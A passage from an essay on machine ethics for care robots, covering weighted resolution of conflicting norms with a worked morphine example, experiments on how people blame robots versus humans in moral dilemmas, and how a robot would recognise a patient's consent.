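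Norms raise a similar problem, since checking every possible action against every norm could quickly overwhelm a machine, as Malle and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper on norm competence. They suggest that the machine should base most of its planning on the few prescriptions for the current context, and ask for clarification when a goal does not match any of them. This saves a lot of computation, but a plan that follows every prescription may still break a prohibition. For example, a robot could knock, announce itself and deliver the right tablets while breaking a prohibition on filming the patient.

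Another objection is that a robot built to be good does not choose to be good, because it cannot do anything else. Malle replies that designers could not program such a robot for every possible future, so it would have to learn new norms and would sometimes act wrongly out of ignorance. He adds that in some situations no option would satisfy every norm, and the robot would have to choose between imperfect options.

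The point about ignorance shows that the robot could fail, but a faulty calculator can also fail, and nobody thinks a calculator chooses. Dilemmas are a better answer, because an instruction to be good does not determine what to do when each option is good in one way and bad in another. The objection would also apply to some nurses who could never bring themselves to hit a patient, yet nobody thinks them less morally competent for it. If people trust character because it is reliable, as Malle says, they have little reason to discount a robot's good behaviour for being reliable.

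### How a machine can weigh conflicting norms

Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) write in *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* that a robot should anticipate norm violations and try to prevent them while it acts. If every available action violates a norm, the robot should be able to justify the one it takes, which requires a way to compare violations.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, developed such a method at Tufts to avoid the weaknesses of two earlier approaches. In standard logics of obligation, a conflict between two obligations implies that everything is obligatory. A robot that ought to relieve pain and ought to wait for the doctor could then prove that it ought to do something unrelated, such as throw out the television. Systems that learn from rewards avoid this problem, but they do not represent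 norms explicitly, so they cannot identify which norms conflict or cite one to justify an action.

They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next", "at some future time" and "until" to ordinary logic to describe sequences of moments. One norm for a cleaning robot is "always, all rooms are clean". Another is that the robot must not talk to a person until that person has stopped talking. The robot also has a model of its surroundings, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each one, and the probability that an action will lead to any other situation.

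The robot may suspend a norm for a moment, but it pays a cost each time. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, give the clearest statement of the calculation. For a course of events τ, the violation cost of norm *i* is

V_i(τ) = min_J Σ_{t ∈ J} γ^t

where J is a set of moments that one could delete from τ so that the remaining moments satisfy the norm. If the robot obeys the norm throughout, nothing has to be deleted and the cost is zero. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less than earlier ones and even an endless violation has a finite cost. The robot then looks for the plan π with the lowest expected total:

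π* = argmin_π E_π [ Σ_i w_i V_i(τ) ]

The weight w_i represents the importance of norm *i*. E_π is the average over the possible outcomes of plan π, with more likely outcomes counting for more. The robot multiplies each norm's violation by its weight, adds up the results, and chooses the plan with the lowest average sum.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a two-room home. They gave keeping the rooms clean a weight of 1, not interrupting people a weight of 5, avoiding damage to the robot a weight of 200, and preventing injury to people a weight of 40,000. The discount factor was 0.99.

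In one scenario, the robot found a puddle that would damage it but would evaporate in three steps. Waiting carried a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, and vacuuming carried a penalty of 200, so the robot waited and cleaned up any new mess in the other room. In another scenario, it found broken glass, which would injure the person living there if they walked in. The person had a 0.125 chance of changing rooms at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step carried a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, but the penalty was only 200, so the robot vacuumed it up.

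The last scenario had the same broken glass, but the robot could warn the person, who was on the phone. The interruption had an expected cost of 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever cost 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 was less than the cost of 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupted the call and then never cleaned up the glass.

Interrupting the call was clearly right, but a person might well disagree with leaving the glass there. That choice depended partly on the discount factor. If the factor had been 0.999, the penalty for leaving the glass would have been about 1,000, and by the same arithmetic the robot would have vacuumed it up, putting a clean home before its own safety. The researchers introduced discounting to keep the sums finite, and they acknowledge that it is debatable whether later wrongs should count for less.

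The penalty for a violation also depends on how long it lasts. This suits a norm about keeping the floor clean, but not one about keeping secrets, which a robot can break in two seconds. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that duration is probably the wrong measure for real moral norms, and think their approach could work with other measures. Computation grows exponentially with the number of norms, because at every step the robot can keep or suspend each one, which gives 16 combinations for four norms and more than a billion for 30. The robot must also know the probabilities in advance, which real robots rarely do.

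### The morphine case in numbers

A simplified version of the method, without time steps or discounting, can handle the morphine case. The numbers here are invented. The weights are 10 for causing serious harm, 4 for acting without the doctor's authority, and 3 for leaving pain untreated. If the robot gives the dose, there is a 0.1 chance of serious harm. It could instead look for another doctor, who would check the chart before approving anything. Assume that this removes the risk of harm and halves the patient's time in pain, and so halves the violation of the norm about pain.

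| Action | Serious harm | No authority | Untreated pain | Total | Total if pain has a weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse and do nothing more | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Seek another doctor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

With the original weights, the robot seeks another doctor, which is probably what most people would want. It does so because someone included that option. If it could only give the dose or refuse, it would have refused. When the robot can look for another doctor, simply refusing is never the best choice under these assumptions, because a failed search leaves the patient no worse off than refusing would.

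If the weight of untreated pain rises from 3 to 12, giving the dose has a penalty of 5 and seeking help has a penalty of 6, so the robot gives morphine without authority. The choice changes when the weight passes 10. A weight of 12 ranks untreated pain above serious harm, which sounds wrong for somebody recovering from a knee operation, but some people would defend it for a patient with only days to live. Even at a weight of 12, the robot would seek a doctor if the chance of serious harm were above 0.2 instead of 0.1.

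The calculation lets a doctor who objects to the robot's choice say exactly why. The doctor might think that the model's risk estimate is too low, that authority should count for more, or that an option is missing. But the method doesn't determine whether the weight for pain should be 3 or 12. The robot compares the options correctly with either weight, and with one of them its choice could get a nurse fired.

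### Where the weights could come from

Malle and colleagues propose basing the weights on how strongly a community demands that its members follow each norm. A robot could estimate this from how many people comply, how forcefully they insist on the norm and how severely they react to violations. This would give it a ranking, but the method also needs ratios between the weights, which the morphine calculation depends on. English speakers agree that "required" is stronger than "suggested", for example, but this does not establish how many broken suggestions are as bad as one broken requirement.

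A robot could also infer the weights from what people do when norms conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) tested this on a grid of nine cells. A simulated agent's goal was to spend time in a good cell in one corner, but the direct route led through a bad cell. The agent's route depended on the weight of avoiding the bad cell relative to that of reaching the good one. It went straight through the bad cell when this ratio was below about 1.82, detoured through the centre between 1.82 and 9.5, took the long way round between 9.5 and 14, and gave up on the good cell above 14. A learning program estimated the weights from ten short runs of each pattern.

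In three of the four cases, the program's estimated weights reproduced the agent's behaviour exactly, and in the fourth they led to the wrong move in some cells. But the estimates could be far from the true weights. When the true weights were 0.5 and 0.5, the program estimated 0.668 and 0.332, because both pairs send the agent along the same route. The morphine case has the same limitation. If every nurse on the ward looks for another doctor, a robot that watches them can infer only that the weight of pain is below 10. That is not enough to determine what it should do for a patient in much worse pain, or on a night when the other doctor is an hour away.

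The program also assumes that the people it watches are following their norms as well as possible. If nurses on an understaffed ward leave patients in pain because they have no time, the robot will infer that relieving pain matters little. Even good nurses may be the wrong model, since people do not always want a robot to resolve a dilemma as a person should.

The people the robot serves may also want different weights. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a care robot works for the person in front of it, the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or the wider community. A patient might give pain a weight of 12, while the hospital's lawyers would rather raise the weight of authority. Sometimes these interests can be reconciled. Arnold and Scheutz describe a vehicle for patients in occupational therapy that doesn't automatically avoid every obstacle, because the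 patients need to learn to steer it themselves. A patient can understand and accept this. But a patient in agony will not accept a robot that gives more weight to the hospital's legal position than to the pain.

A single weight for each norm may be too simple. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who called obligations such as keeping promises prima facie, meaning that each one counts but others can outweigh it. In Ross's example, a promise conflicts with a chance to prevent a serious accident. People resolve such conflicts by considering how relevant and how strong each norm is in the situation. Preventing the accident easily outweighs a promise to meet a friend for coffee, but it might not outweigh a promise to bring somebody their insulin. A robot would therefore need to set the weights again for each situation, which takes much of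 the judgment that the weights were supposed to replace.

### Rules, learning and language models

Rules with exceptions can settle some conflicts without weights. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others agree on rules that contain "unless" clauses, and software then checks the rules for problems. One rule required the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user did not assent, in which case it was forbidden to call during those four minutes. Another required it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

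The checks found two faults. First, if the user fell, refused help and the smoke alarm then went off, one rule required the robot to call for help and the other forbade it. The researchers resolved this conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute. Second, the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because an unconscious person cannot assent. The revised rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent, so the robot needs a new ability to check for responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?"

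A robot can have a good rule and still act on it too late. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a design whose engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. In the model of this design, the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal when the user fell, and it took more than four minutes to do the right thing. The verification software found this sequence of events before anyone had built the robot.

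Nobody can check a person's character in a comparable way, which is a strong argument for explicit rules wherever designers can foresee the situation. But the software cannot decide which of two conflicting values should take priority. Calinescu and colleagues leave that decision to the people involved, and would cancel a project if those people could not agree. For the morphine case, designers could write the rule "ask the supervising doctor, unless the doctor is unreachable, in which case call another". If nobody answers, the robot has no guidance unless someone has written a further exception.

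Rules also need sharp boundaries, which real situations often lack. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) deals with a robot that must decide whether to open the curtains for a distressed user, which may let others see the user. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be true to a degree, so the robot can balance privacy against the user's wishes and health based on its estimate of how distressed the user is. This avoids a sudden change of behaviour at an arbitrary threshold, but designers still have to define "highly distressed".

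Engineers have also kept weights on norms and improved how robots handle uncertain beliefs. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give the example of a self-driving car with an ambulance behind it. The car should move right to let the ambulance pass (weight 1), but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist. Their method compares the worst case that the car's beliefs allow for each action. Moving right could violate the norm with weight 2, while staying put violates the norm with weight 1, so the car stays put.

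They then rewrite the norms to refer to the car's beliefs. The car must move right if it believes that an ambulance is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. These norms never apply at the same time, so the car no longer needs to rank them. If all the norms take this form and the car's beliefs are accurate, finding the best decision becomes a standard optimisation problem that existing software can solve. Careful wording can remove some conflicts, but someone first had to decide that a possible cyclist matters more than a delayed ambulance.

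Engesser and Ciabattoni compare worst cases because the possibilities that a robot cannot exclude need not be equally likely, so it has no basis for a simple average. This changes the answer in the morphine case. Giving the dose without authority would have a worst-case penalty of 10 + 4 = 14 instead of 5, and the robot would seek another doctor even if pain had a weight of 12. But with the original weights, a dose the doctor had approved would still have a worst-case penalty of 10, against 3 for leaving the patient in pain. The robot would then never give morphine to anyone unless it could rule out serious harm completely, which is absurd. Where good estimates of risk exist, as they do for many drugs, the average is the better guide. The designer has to choose between the two rules as well as set the weights, and that choice is a moral decision about how cautious to be.

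A robot can also learn how to act by trial and error, which engineers call reinforcement learning. It tries actions, usually in a simulation, and repeats those that earn a reward. Kasenberg and Scheutz object that a reward for each situation cannot capture norms that depend on the order of events, that rewards are hard to interpret, and that they may not carry over to a new setting. If the training examples contain norm conflicts, the robot will learn some compromise between the norms, but it will be hard to tell what that compromise is. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) constrains an agent that otherwise maximises its reward with explicit obligations and prohibitions, which represent the norms of a given setting. The method does not yet deal with conflicts between the constraints, so it would not help with the morphine case.

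Given a description of the ward, a language model can suggest options that the designers did not foresee and give reasons for preferring one. It does not need a list of rules or a reward for each new situation. This makes the frame problem less serious than it was in 2015, but a model still has to identify which norms matter when nobody mentions them.

Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested this with everyday requests. In a typical scene, someone cooking asks for "the mug" when one clean mug and two dirty ones are within reach. The right choice depends on a norm, since someone serving drinks wants a clean mug and someone washing up wants a dirty one. The researchers first gave such scenes to 210 people and kept the 51 in which the expected object won or tied the vote. From these they generated 9,000 variants, including 2,000 in which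 norms conflict, for example over whether to pick up something hazardous or something dirty first.

Given only a description of the scene and a formal version of it, the 12 models chose the expected object 44.1% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-4.1, did so 59.6% of the time. When the researchers added a list of the norms, the average rose to 70.5% and GPT-4.1 reached 99.6%, so GPT-4.1 must have resolved nearly all the conflicts between norms as well. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well recognise more of the norms without a list. In the scenes where norms conflicted, only 31% to 37% of people's responses picked the expected object and nothing else, so a model that chose something different was not always making a mistake.

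The large improvement still suggests that a capable model can apply norms better than it can find them. The hospital would have to supply the norms for the ward and their order of priority, just as a designer has to supply weights for the formula. Otherwise, the model will use whatever priorities it picked up in training. In their audit of such priorities, Ng and Kasneci forced each model to choose between two options, such as a therapy session for three people with dementia and one for a single resident. The best choice in the morphine case was a third option, but the forced choice in the audit could not show whether a model would look for one, such as asking whether the single resident could join the group.

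A care robot could combine these approaches. A language model could recognise the patient's plea as a moral matter and list the options, including the second doctor. Fixed rules could exclude any dose above a safe limit, regardless of the patient's arguments or the model's output. A weighted comparison could then choose among the remaining options, using weights that doctors, nurses and patients had discussed and the hospital had published. If two options had similar scores, a small error in a weight or probability could reverse the result, so the robot should leave the decision to a person.

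If the robot can't reach the doctor, it may have nobody to leave the decision to. The hospital can prepare for this by having the doctor write down, at the start of the night, how much extra morphine the patient may have and how often. The robot could then give that much on the doctor's authority, and the two norms would conflict only if the patient needed more.

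## How people judge a robot's moral decisions

Designers who make a robot weigh norms as a good nurse does assume that a competent robot should decide as a competent person would. The public might instead expect a robot to give more weight than a person does to the number of lives at stake, or might allow it less freedom in how it treats a patient. Psychologists study these expectations by describing a hard decision, varying whether a human or a robot makes it, and asking people to judge it.

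### The runaway train in the mine

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) compared how people judge a human and a robot in a version of the trolley problem, using two experiments with 316 people in total. Either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting the rails in a coal mine. A train without brakes is carrying four miners towards a wall. Switching it to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. Participants judged whether switching was permissible, whether the agent's decision was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved.

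| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is permissible | 65% | 78% |
| Switching was wrong | 49% | 13% |
| Not switching was wrong | 15% | 30% |
| Average blame for switching (out of 100) | 53.8 | 40.6 |
| Average blame for not switching (out of 100) | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Far more people condemned the human than the robot for switching, and twice as many condemned the robot as the human for not switching. Most people thought the human was allowed to switch, but they still blamed him more for switching than for doing nothing. Malle and colleagues concluded that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots.

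That conclusion combines a claim about norms (what an agent may or should do) with a claim about blame, which also depends on the agent's reasons. The claim about norms has not held up well. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed 127 responses from the first experiment and found that 73.5% called switching permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The paper also mentions unpublished American replications in which the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable.

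The difference in how much people blame humans and robots has replicated more consistently. Across a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants, it averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists regard as small. People blamed humans and robots about equally for sacrificing one miner to save four, but blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing and letting the four die.

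### What the robot looks like

Someone who reads about a "repair robot" has to imagine what it looks like. For *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz worked with a designer to add drawings to the story. They compared the repairman with a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot and a stationary AI. The two robots had identical written descriptions.

In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants blamed the mechanical robot more for not switching (31.4) than for switching (24.0). They blamed the repairman more for switching (47.9) than for not switching (27.8), and showed the same pattern for the humanoid robot and the AI. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people judge only mechanical robots differently. But when they compared the two robots directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). The contrast between the human and the mechanical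 robot also disappeared when the wording changed from switching the train onto the side rail to directing it "toward the single miner".

A second experiment, with 941 people, did not replicate the result. Participants blamed every agent more for acting than for not acting. In the third, 423 people read about an agent who could stop the train by opening a chute and dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks. The difference between the human and the mechanical robot returned, but weakly (p = 0.08). For a version without pictures, Malle and Scheutz report p = 0.031, but their test statistic gives about 0.06 on the usual two-sided test. None of the three experiments found a reliable difference in judgments of wrongness, although that difference had been the most striking result in 2015.

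Research from 2016 found that people blamed a mechanical-looking robot less than a human for sacrificing someone to save others. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) used photorealistic images and found that people condemned "creepy" robots more than humans or pleasant-looking robots for such a sacrifice, and one of the creepy robots looked very mechanical. Appearance probably matters, but researchers cannot yet tell designers which features have which effect.

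### Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues gave a translation of the switch story to 503 people in Japan. They then ran the chute story in Japan and the United States, with 712 Japanese and 422 American participants in the final analysis. They expected norms to vary between cultures and blame to vary less, since judging blame relies on ways of understanding other people's minds that cultures largely share.

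Responses to the chute story partly supported this. In Japan, 50.6% thought the robot was permitted to open the chute and 39.7% thought the human was. Americans made almost no distinction (54.8% and 56.8%). Across both countries, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for opening the chute, but blamed the robot more for leaving it closed (23.7 vs. 14.3).

The difference in blame was not significant in the American sample alone, so the result only modestly supports a pattern first seen among Americans. The difference was clearer among participants who had called the sacrifice permissible and then learned that the agent had refrained. In both countries, they gave the robot almost 17 points more blame than the human. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had found no such difference, and *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites it as evidence that people apply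 the same norms to humans and robots. However, Komatsu's methods differed in several ways from the American ones.

### Two meanings of "more blame for inaction"

The 2016 paper describes the original finding as people blaming robots more for inaction than for action. The 2015 results do not show this, since the robot's average blame was 40.6 for switching and 31.8 for not switching.

The confusion comes from mixing up two comparisons. In 2015, people blamed the robot more than the human for inaction, but they did not blame the robot more for inaction than for action. These papers use a statistical test of whether the gap between blame for acting and blame for refraining differs between the two agents. In 2015 the gap was 35.6 points for the human and 8.8 for the robot. The test can therefore give a positive result whichever choice people blame the robot for more.

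The table gives average blame for acting, then for refraining. The last column is the human's gap between the two minus the robot's. In the 2016 rows, the robot is either the mechanical one or one without a picture.

| Experiment | Human | Robot | Difference between gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015 | 53.8 / 18.2 | 40.6 / 31.8 | 26.8 |
| Malle and Scheutz, switch, neutral wording | 47.9 / 27.8 | 24.0 / 31.4 | 27.5 |
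| Malle and Scheutz, failed replication | 18.1 more for acting | 13.4 more for acting | 4.7 |
| Malle and Scheutz, chute, no picture | 53.0 / 22.3 | 26.4 / 26.4 | 30.7 |
| Malle and Scheutz, chute, picture | 49.9 / 32.2 | 33.6 / 38.7 | 22.8 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | 38.3 / 22.0 | 36.3 / 30.4 | 10.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, both countries | 41.2 / 14.3 | 42.4 / 23.7 | 8.2 |

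The difference between the gaps has the same sign in every row but varies greatly in size. People blamed the robot more for refraining than for acting in only two rows, both with a drawing of a mechanical robot. The 2016 paper's description therefore fits some of that paper's results better than it fits the 2015 results.

### A missile strike

If people simply wanted machines to save the greater number, they should want this in other settings too. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested a military case modelled on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child is in the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

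In the first of three studies, with 720 people, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the machines, 20% thought cancelling was wrong and 28% thought launching was wrong. Blame followed the same pattern. In the mine dilemma, people had judged the robot more harshly than the human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save others, but here they judged the human more harshly for cancelling.

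Different norms do not explain this either. When the researchers asked other participants beforehand what the agent should do, support for launching was 83% for the pilot, 80% for the drone and 83% for the AI. Malle and colleagues suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, so he could justify launching by his commanders' approval and had less justification for going against it. People may have thought of the machines as more independent, and so given them less credit for following orders.

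To test this, the researchers told some participants that the pilot had checked with his commanders and received full authority to decide. Participants blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed this pilot only 8.5 points more (p = 0.07 for the change). When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. This evidence for the explanation is suggestive, and it applies only to people who accept that a machine can make a moral decision. The researchers excluded those who did not. In the first study, they excluded 29% of the participants who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone.

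A similar explanation may work for the mine case. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine themselves as the repairman and see why he might not bring himself to kill someone, but find this harder with a robot. On this view, people apply much the same standard to both agents but accept different justifications or excuses from them. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no difference between humans and machines in two studies that varied whether an agent had violated a norm. People blamed violators more, and by a similar amount for both. One would expect this result if neither agent has an excuse that the other lacks.

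### One innocent person or two culpable ones

In the trolley problem, the choice that saves more lives is also the only one that requires action. So people who blame a robot for letting four miners die may want it to choose by the number of lives saved, or they may just expect a repair robot to act in an emergency.

Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, separated these possibilities in eight experiments with 3,752 people. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two who caused the accident. Both options involve acting, but rescuing the two saves more lives.

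People preferred the robot lifeguard to save the innocent fisherman rather than the two motorboaters. In the first experiment, with 216 Finnish speakers, participants rated saving the fisherman about one point higher on a seven-point scale of moral approval. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and not significant. In the combined data, people also preferred the human to save the innocent party, but less strongly than they did for the robot.

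In another experiment, either everyone was to blame for the crash or nobody was. In both cases, people wanted the lifeguard to save two people rather than one. They rated a robot that saved only one about half a point less acceptable than a human who did the same, but rated the robot and the human about the same for saving two. So people judged the robot more harshly than the human only when it made the bad choice. Similarly, the meta-analysis of the experiments found that people approved of the robot less than the human for saving the culpable party, but not for saving the innocent one.

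Sundvall and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may sympathise with a human who faces a terrible decision, or take into account that a human lifeguard risks drowning. They may also feel that a robot has to justify its use by choosing better than a person. The experiments cannot distinguish between these reasons, and they tested only choices between saving two people and saving one. If more culpable people were in danger, participants might favour saving them over one innocent person.

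*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. Most of the experiments were about a patient in a long coma who was unlikely to wake up. People approved less when an AI doctor turned off life support than when a human doctor did, even if the AI only recommended it and a human made the decision. They approved of both doctors about equally for keeping the patient alive.

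The difference disappeared when a conscious patient asked for the respirator to be removed, and it shrank when both doctors were described as highly competent. In the final experiment, which had no human doctor for comparison, people preferred an algorithm that could explain its decision, but only by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. An accuracy gain of about 12 percentage points would have made up for the lack of an explanation. Laakasuo and colleagues had registered hypotheses in advance, but none held consistently, so they treat the series as exploratory. They know of no theory that predicts which decisions people will judge differently when a machine makes them.

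### Whether people want machines to decide at all

All these experiments present the robot as the one that decides. But in the nine studies reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind.

Psychologists divide the perception of minds into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. In the 2016 experiment with the chute, people rated robots at 3.55 out of 7 for agency but only 1.61 for experience. Robots' perceived inability to feel could explain a general reluctance to let machines decide, but not why people object to an AI that turns off life support and accept one that leaves it on, since the AI lacks feelings in both cases. Komatsu and colleagues found that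 Japanese participants credited robots with more agency and experience than Americans did, but this did not account for the difference in norm judgments between the two countries.

Beliefs about a robot's mind are also easy to change. When Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave robots different backstories, people credited the robots that had emotional backstories with more moral knowledge. Seven experiments in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* suggest that ordinary verbs may have a similar effect. People held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones when the descriptions used mental language, but they gave robots more praise for good consequences when the researchers removed that language and clarified the question. The robot in the mine story "recognizes" the danger and "decides" what to do, so participants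 may have attributed more of a mind to it than they would to a real machine.

In the first experiment with drawings, 35.5% of participants also rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, and often set the blame scale to zero. Whether blaming a robot could be justified is a separate question, but a designer cannot ignore these people as a researcher can, because some patients and relatives will share their view.

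### From reactions to design standards

A designer who treated the experiments as a specification could justify two different designs. If the aim were to build the robot that people blame least, it would let four miners die, because on the 2015 averages people blamed the robot less for refraining than for switching. But the robot would switch if the designer chose the action that fewer people called wrong.

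Answers about norms are better evidence for a design standard because people give them before knowing what the agent did. In the American replications and the military studies, people gave similar answers about what humans and machines may or should do. This supports having robots follow, by default, the norms that apply to a competent person in the same role, with a reason given for any special norm. But even if a clear majority calls the sacrifice permissible, that does not establish that a robot must make it.

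Blame is a poor guide to what a robot should do because it leaves room for excuses. People may forgive a repairman who could not bring himself to kill one miner, even if they think he should have. They may also forgive a nurse at the end of a double shift who refuses a patient morphine and forgets to call another doctor. A robot that does not get tired has no such excuse, and nobody would want its designers to copy the nurse's lapse. A competent robot should aim to do what a competent person ought to do, which is sometimes more than people would demand of someone tired or frightened. A robot's duties can also differ from a person's because their situations differ. A human lifeguard may refuse to enter water that would probably kill him, but a robot that cannot drown has less reason to stay out.

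The public's norms may be wrong. If designers followed people's preference for saving innocent victims, a rescue robot would leave two people to drown because they had caused an accident. Ambulance crews treat a drunk driver according to medical need, and there are good reasons to hold a robot to the same rule. The robot would have only seconds to decide who was at fault, without knowing whether the motorboat's steering had failed. Designers can learn from surveys that this rule will be unpopular and prepare to defend it.

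Some influences on people's judgments don't belong in a standard. Whether a robot ought to switch the train cannot depend on whether an artist drew it with a human shape. But a manufacturer could use such effects to choose a body that makes people more forgiving of its product's mistakes. Malle and colleagues draw a design lesson from the military studies, that a robot must be explicitly embedded in social relations and norms if people are to treat it like a human. This is good advice if the relations are real. A robot nurse should tell the patient that it is acting on the doctor's written instructions, if it is. If no doctor has looked at the case, that statement would falsely claim a doctor's authority.

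The experiments are more useful for predicting complaints, though their predictions for the morphine case conflict. The results from the mine dilemma suggest that people would blame a robot especially harshly if it refused the dose and did nothing more. The life-support studies suggest that people would object if the robot took a drastic step on its own, and Laakasuo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people accepted forced medication from a human nurse but not from a robot. Calling another doctor might avoid both reactions, but none of these experiments included such an option. Before using such a robot, a hospital could describe all three choices to patients and staff and ask them what the robot should do and how much they would blame it.

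## Consent

Consent is a person's willingness to permit an act that would otherwise wrong them. An injection that would otherwise be treatment is what lawyers call battery if the patient has not consented. A hospital may learn from a survey what most of its patients would accept from a robot nurse, but only the individual patient can settle whether she agrees to an injection now.

In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) set out what a robot would have to understand about consent. They quote the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who says consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. Judges have spent centuries working out when somebody has agreed to something, so they take their categories from tort law, under which people who wrong others owe them damages. Most of their examples are far too minor to go to court, such as a waiter folding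 a guest's napkin while she is in the bathroom.

Consent removes only some objections to an act. The patient who begs for morphine clearly consents to the injection, so the robot would not wrong him by touching him or using a needle. But he cannot waive the norm that a doctor must approve the dose. Criminal law limits consent in a similar way. In Massachusetts, a person who injures a willing partner with a dangerous weapon may still be guilty of a crime.

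### Why consent is not a sixth element

Malle's five elements are all capacities of the agent who acts, whereas consent comes from the person acted on, which is probably the best reason for leaving it off the list. Recognising consent takes capacities already on the list. The robot needs norms to know that an injection requires permission and who can give it. It needs judgment to work out what the patient is willing to allow, much as it would to work out whether a nurse meant to double a dose. It also needs communication to ask a question and understand the answer.

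A designer could handle consent entirely within the system of norms, by making "the patient has not agreed" part of the context in which a norm against touching applies. This works only up to a point because, unlike the fact of being in a library, this part of the context can change with one word from the patient, and nobody else on the ward can change it for her. The robot's record of who may suspend the norm therefore has to name her.

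Giving consent differs from recognising it. To consent on its own behalf, a robot would need interests that somebody could violate, and the argument for partial competence leaves open whether any machine has them. Sarathy and colleagues discuss a man who shouts abuse at his robot assistant. They argue that even if the robot's consent is irrelevant because it is a machine, the abuse may still distress a third person who is watching and set a bad tone for everyone. That is a good reason to object to the shouting, whether or not the robot can consent.

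It is therefore enough for a partly competent machine to recognise consent. This includes software that accepts terms and conditions for its owner, because it only passes on the owner's consent, and to do that properly it has to recognise whether the owner has given any.

### The forms of consent

Sarathy and colleagues distinguish five forms.

- Actual consent is a person's real willingness to permit the act. It is express if she puts it into words, as when a diner tells the waiter "You may take my plate", and inferred if her conduct shows it, as when she holds out her glass for water.
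- Apparent consent exists when the person does not consent but the other party reasonably believes that she does. At the end of a successful meeting, a man shakes the hand of someone who, unknown to him, objects to being touched.
- Presumed consent covers someone who knows that the other person has not consented but reasonably believes that she would if asked. A tourist taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions.
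- Constructive consent applies even if the person objects, on the ground that a reasonable person would agree. A police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident, although the driver demands to turn round and leave.
- Reluctant consent is consent without enthusiasm. A taxi driver takes a route through a part of town that the passenger associates with a past trauma, and the passenger says nothing.

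Of the first four, only actual consent makes the act right. The man who shook hands has an excuse, but he still did something the other person did not want. A robot in his position ought to apologise and remember that she did not want it, because it could not reasonably believe next time that she agrees. Constructive consent is hardly consent, since the driver said no. It would be more honest to say that the officer may overrule him.

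A person can expressly say yes and still be reluctant to some degree. The taxi driver might have a good defence in court, but Sarathy and colleagues think he should notice if the passenger closes her eyes or looks away from the window, and consider another route. They leave open whether he had a duty to offer another route from the start. The case for a duty to offer alternatives is stronger for a care robot. If a patient turns her face to the wall and lets the robot wash her, she may be putting up with it because she thinks she will otherwise stay dirty.

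Consent also has to meet several conditions before it counts.

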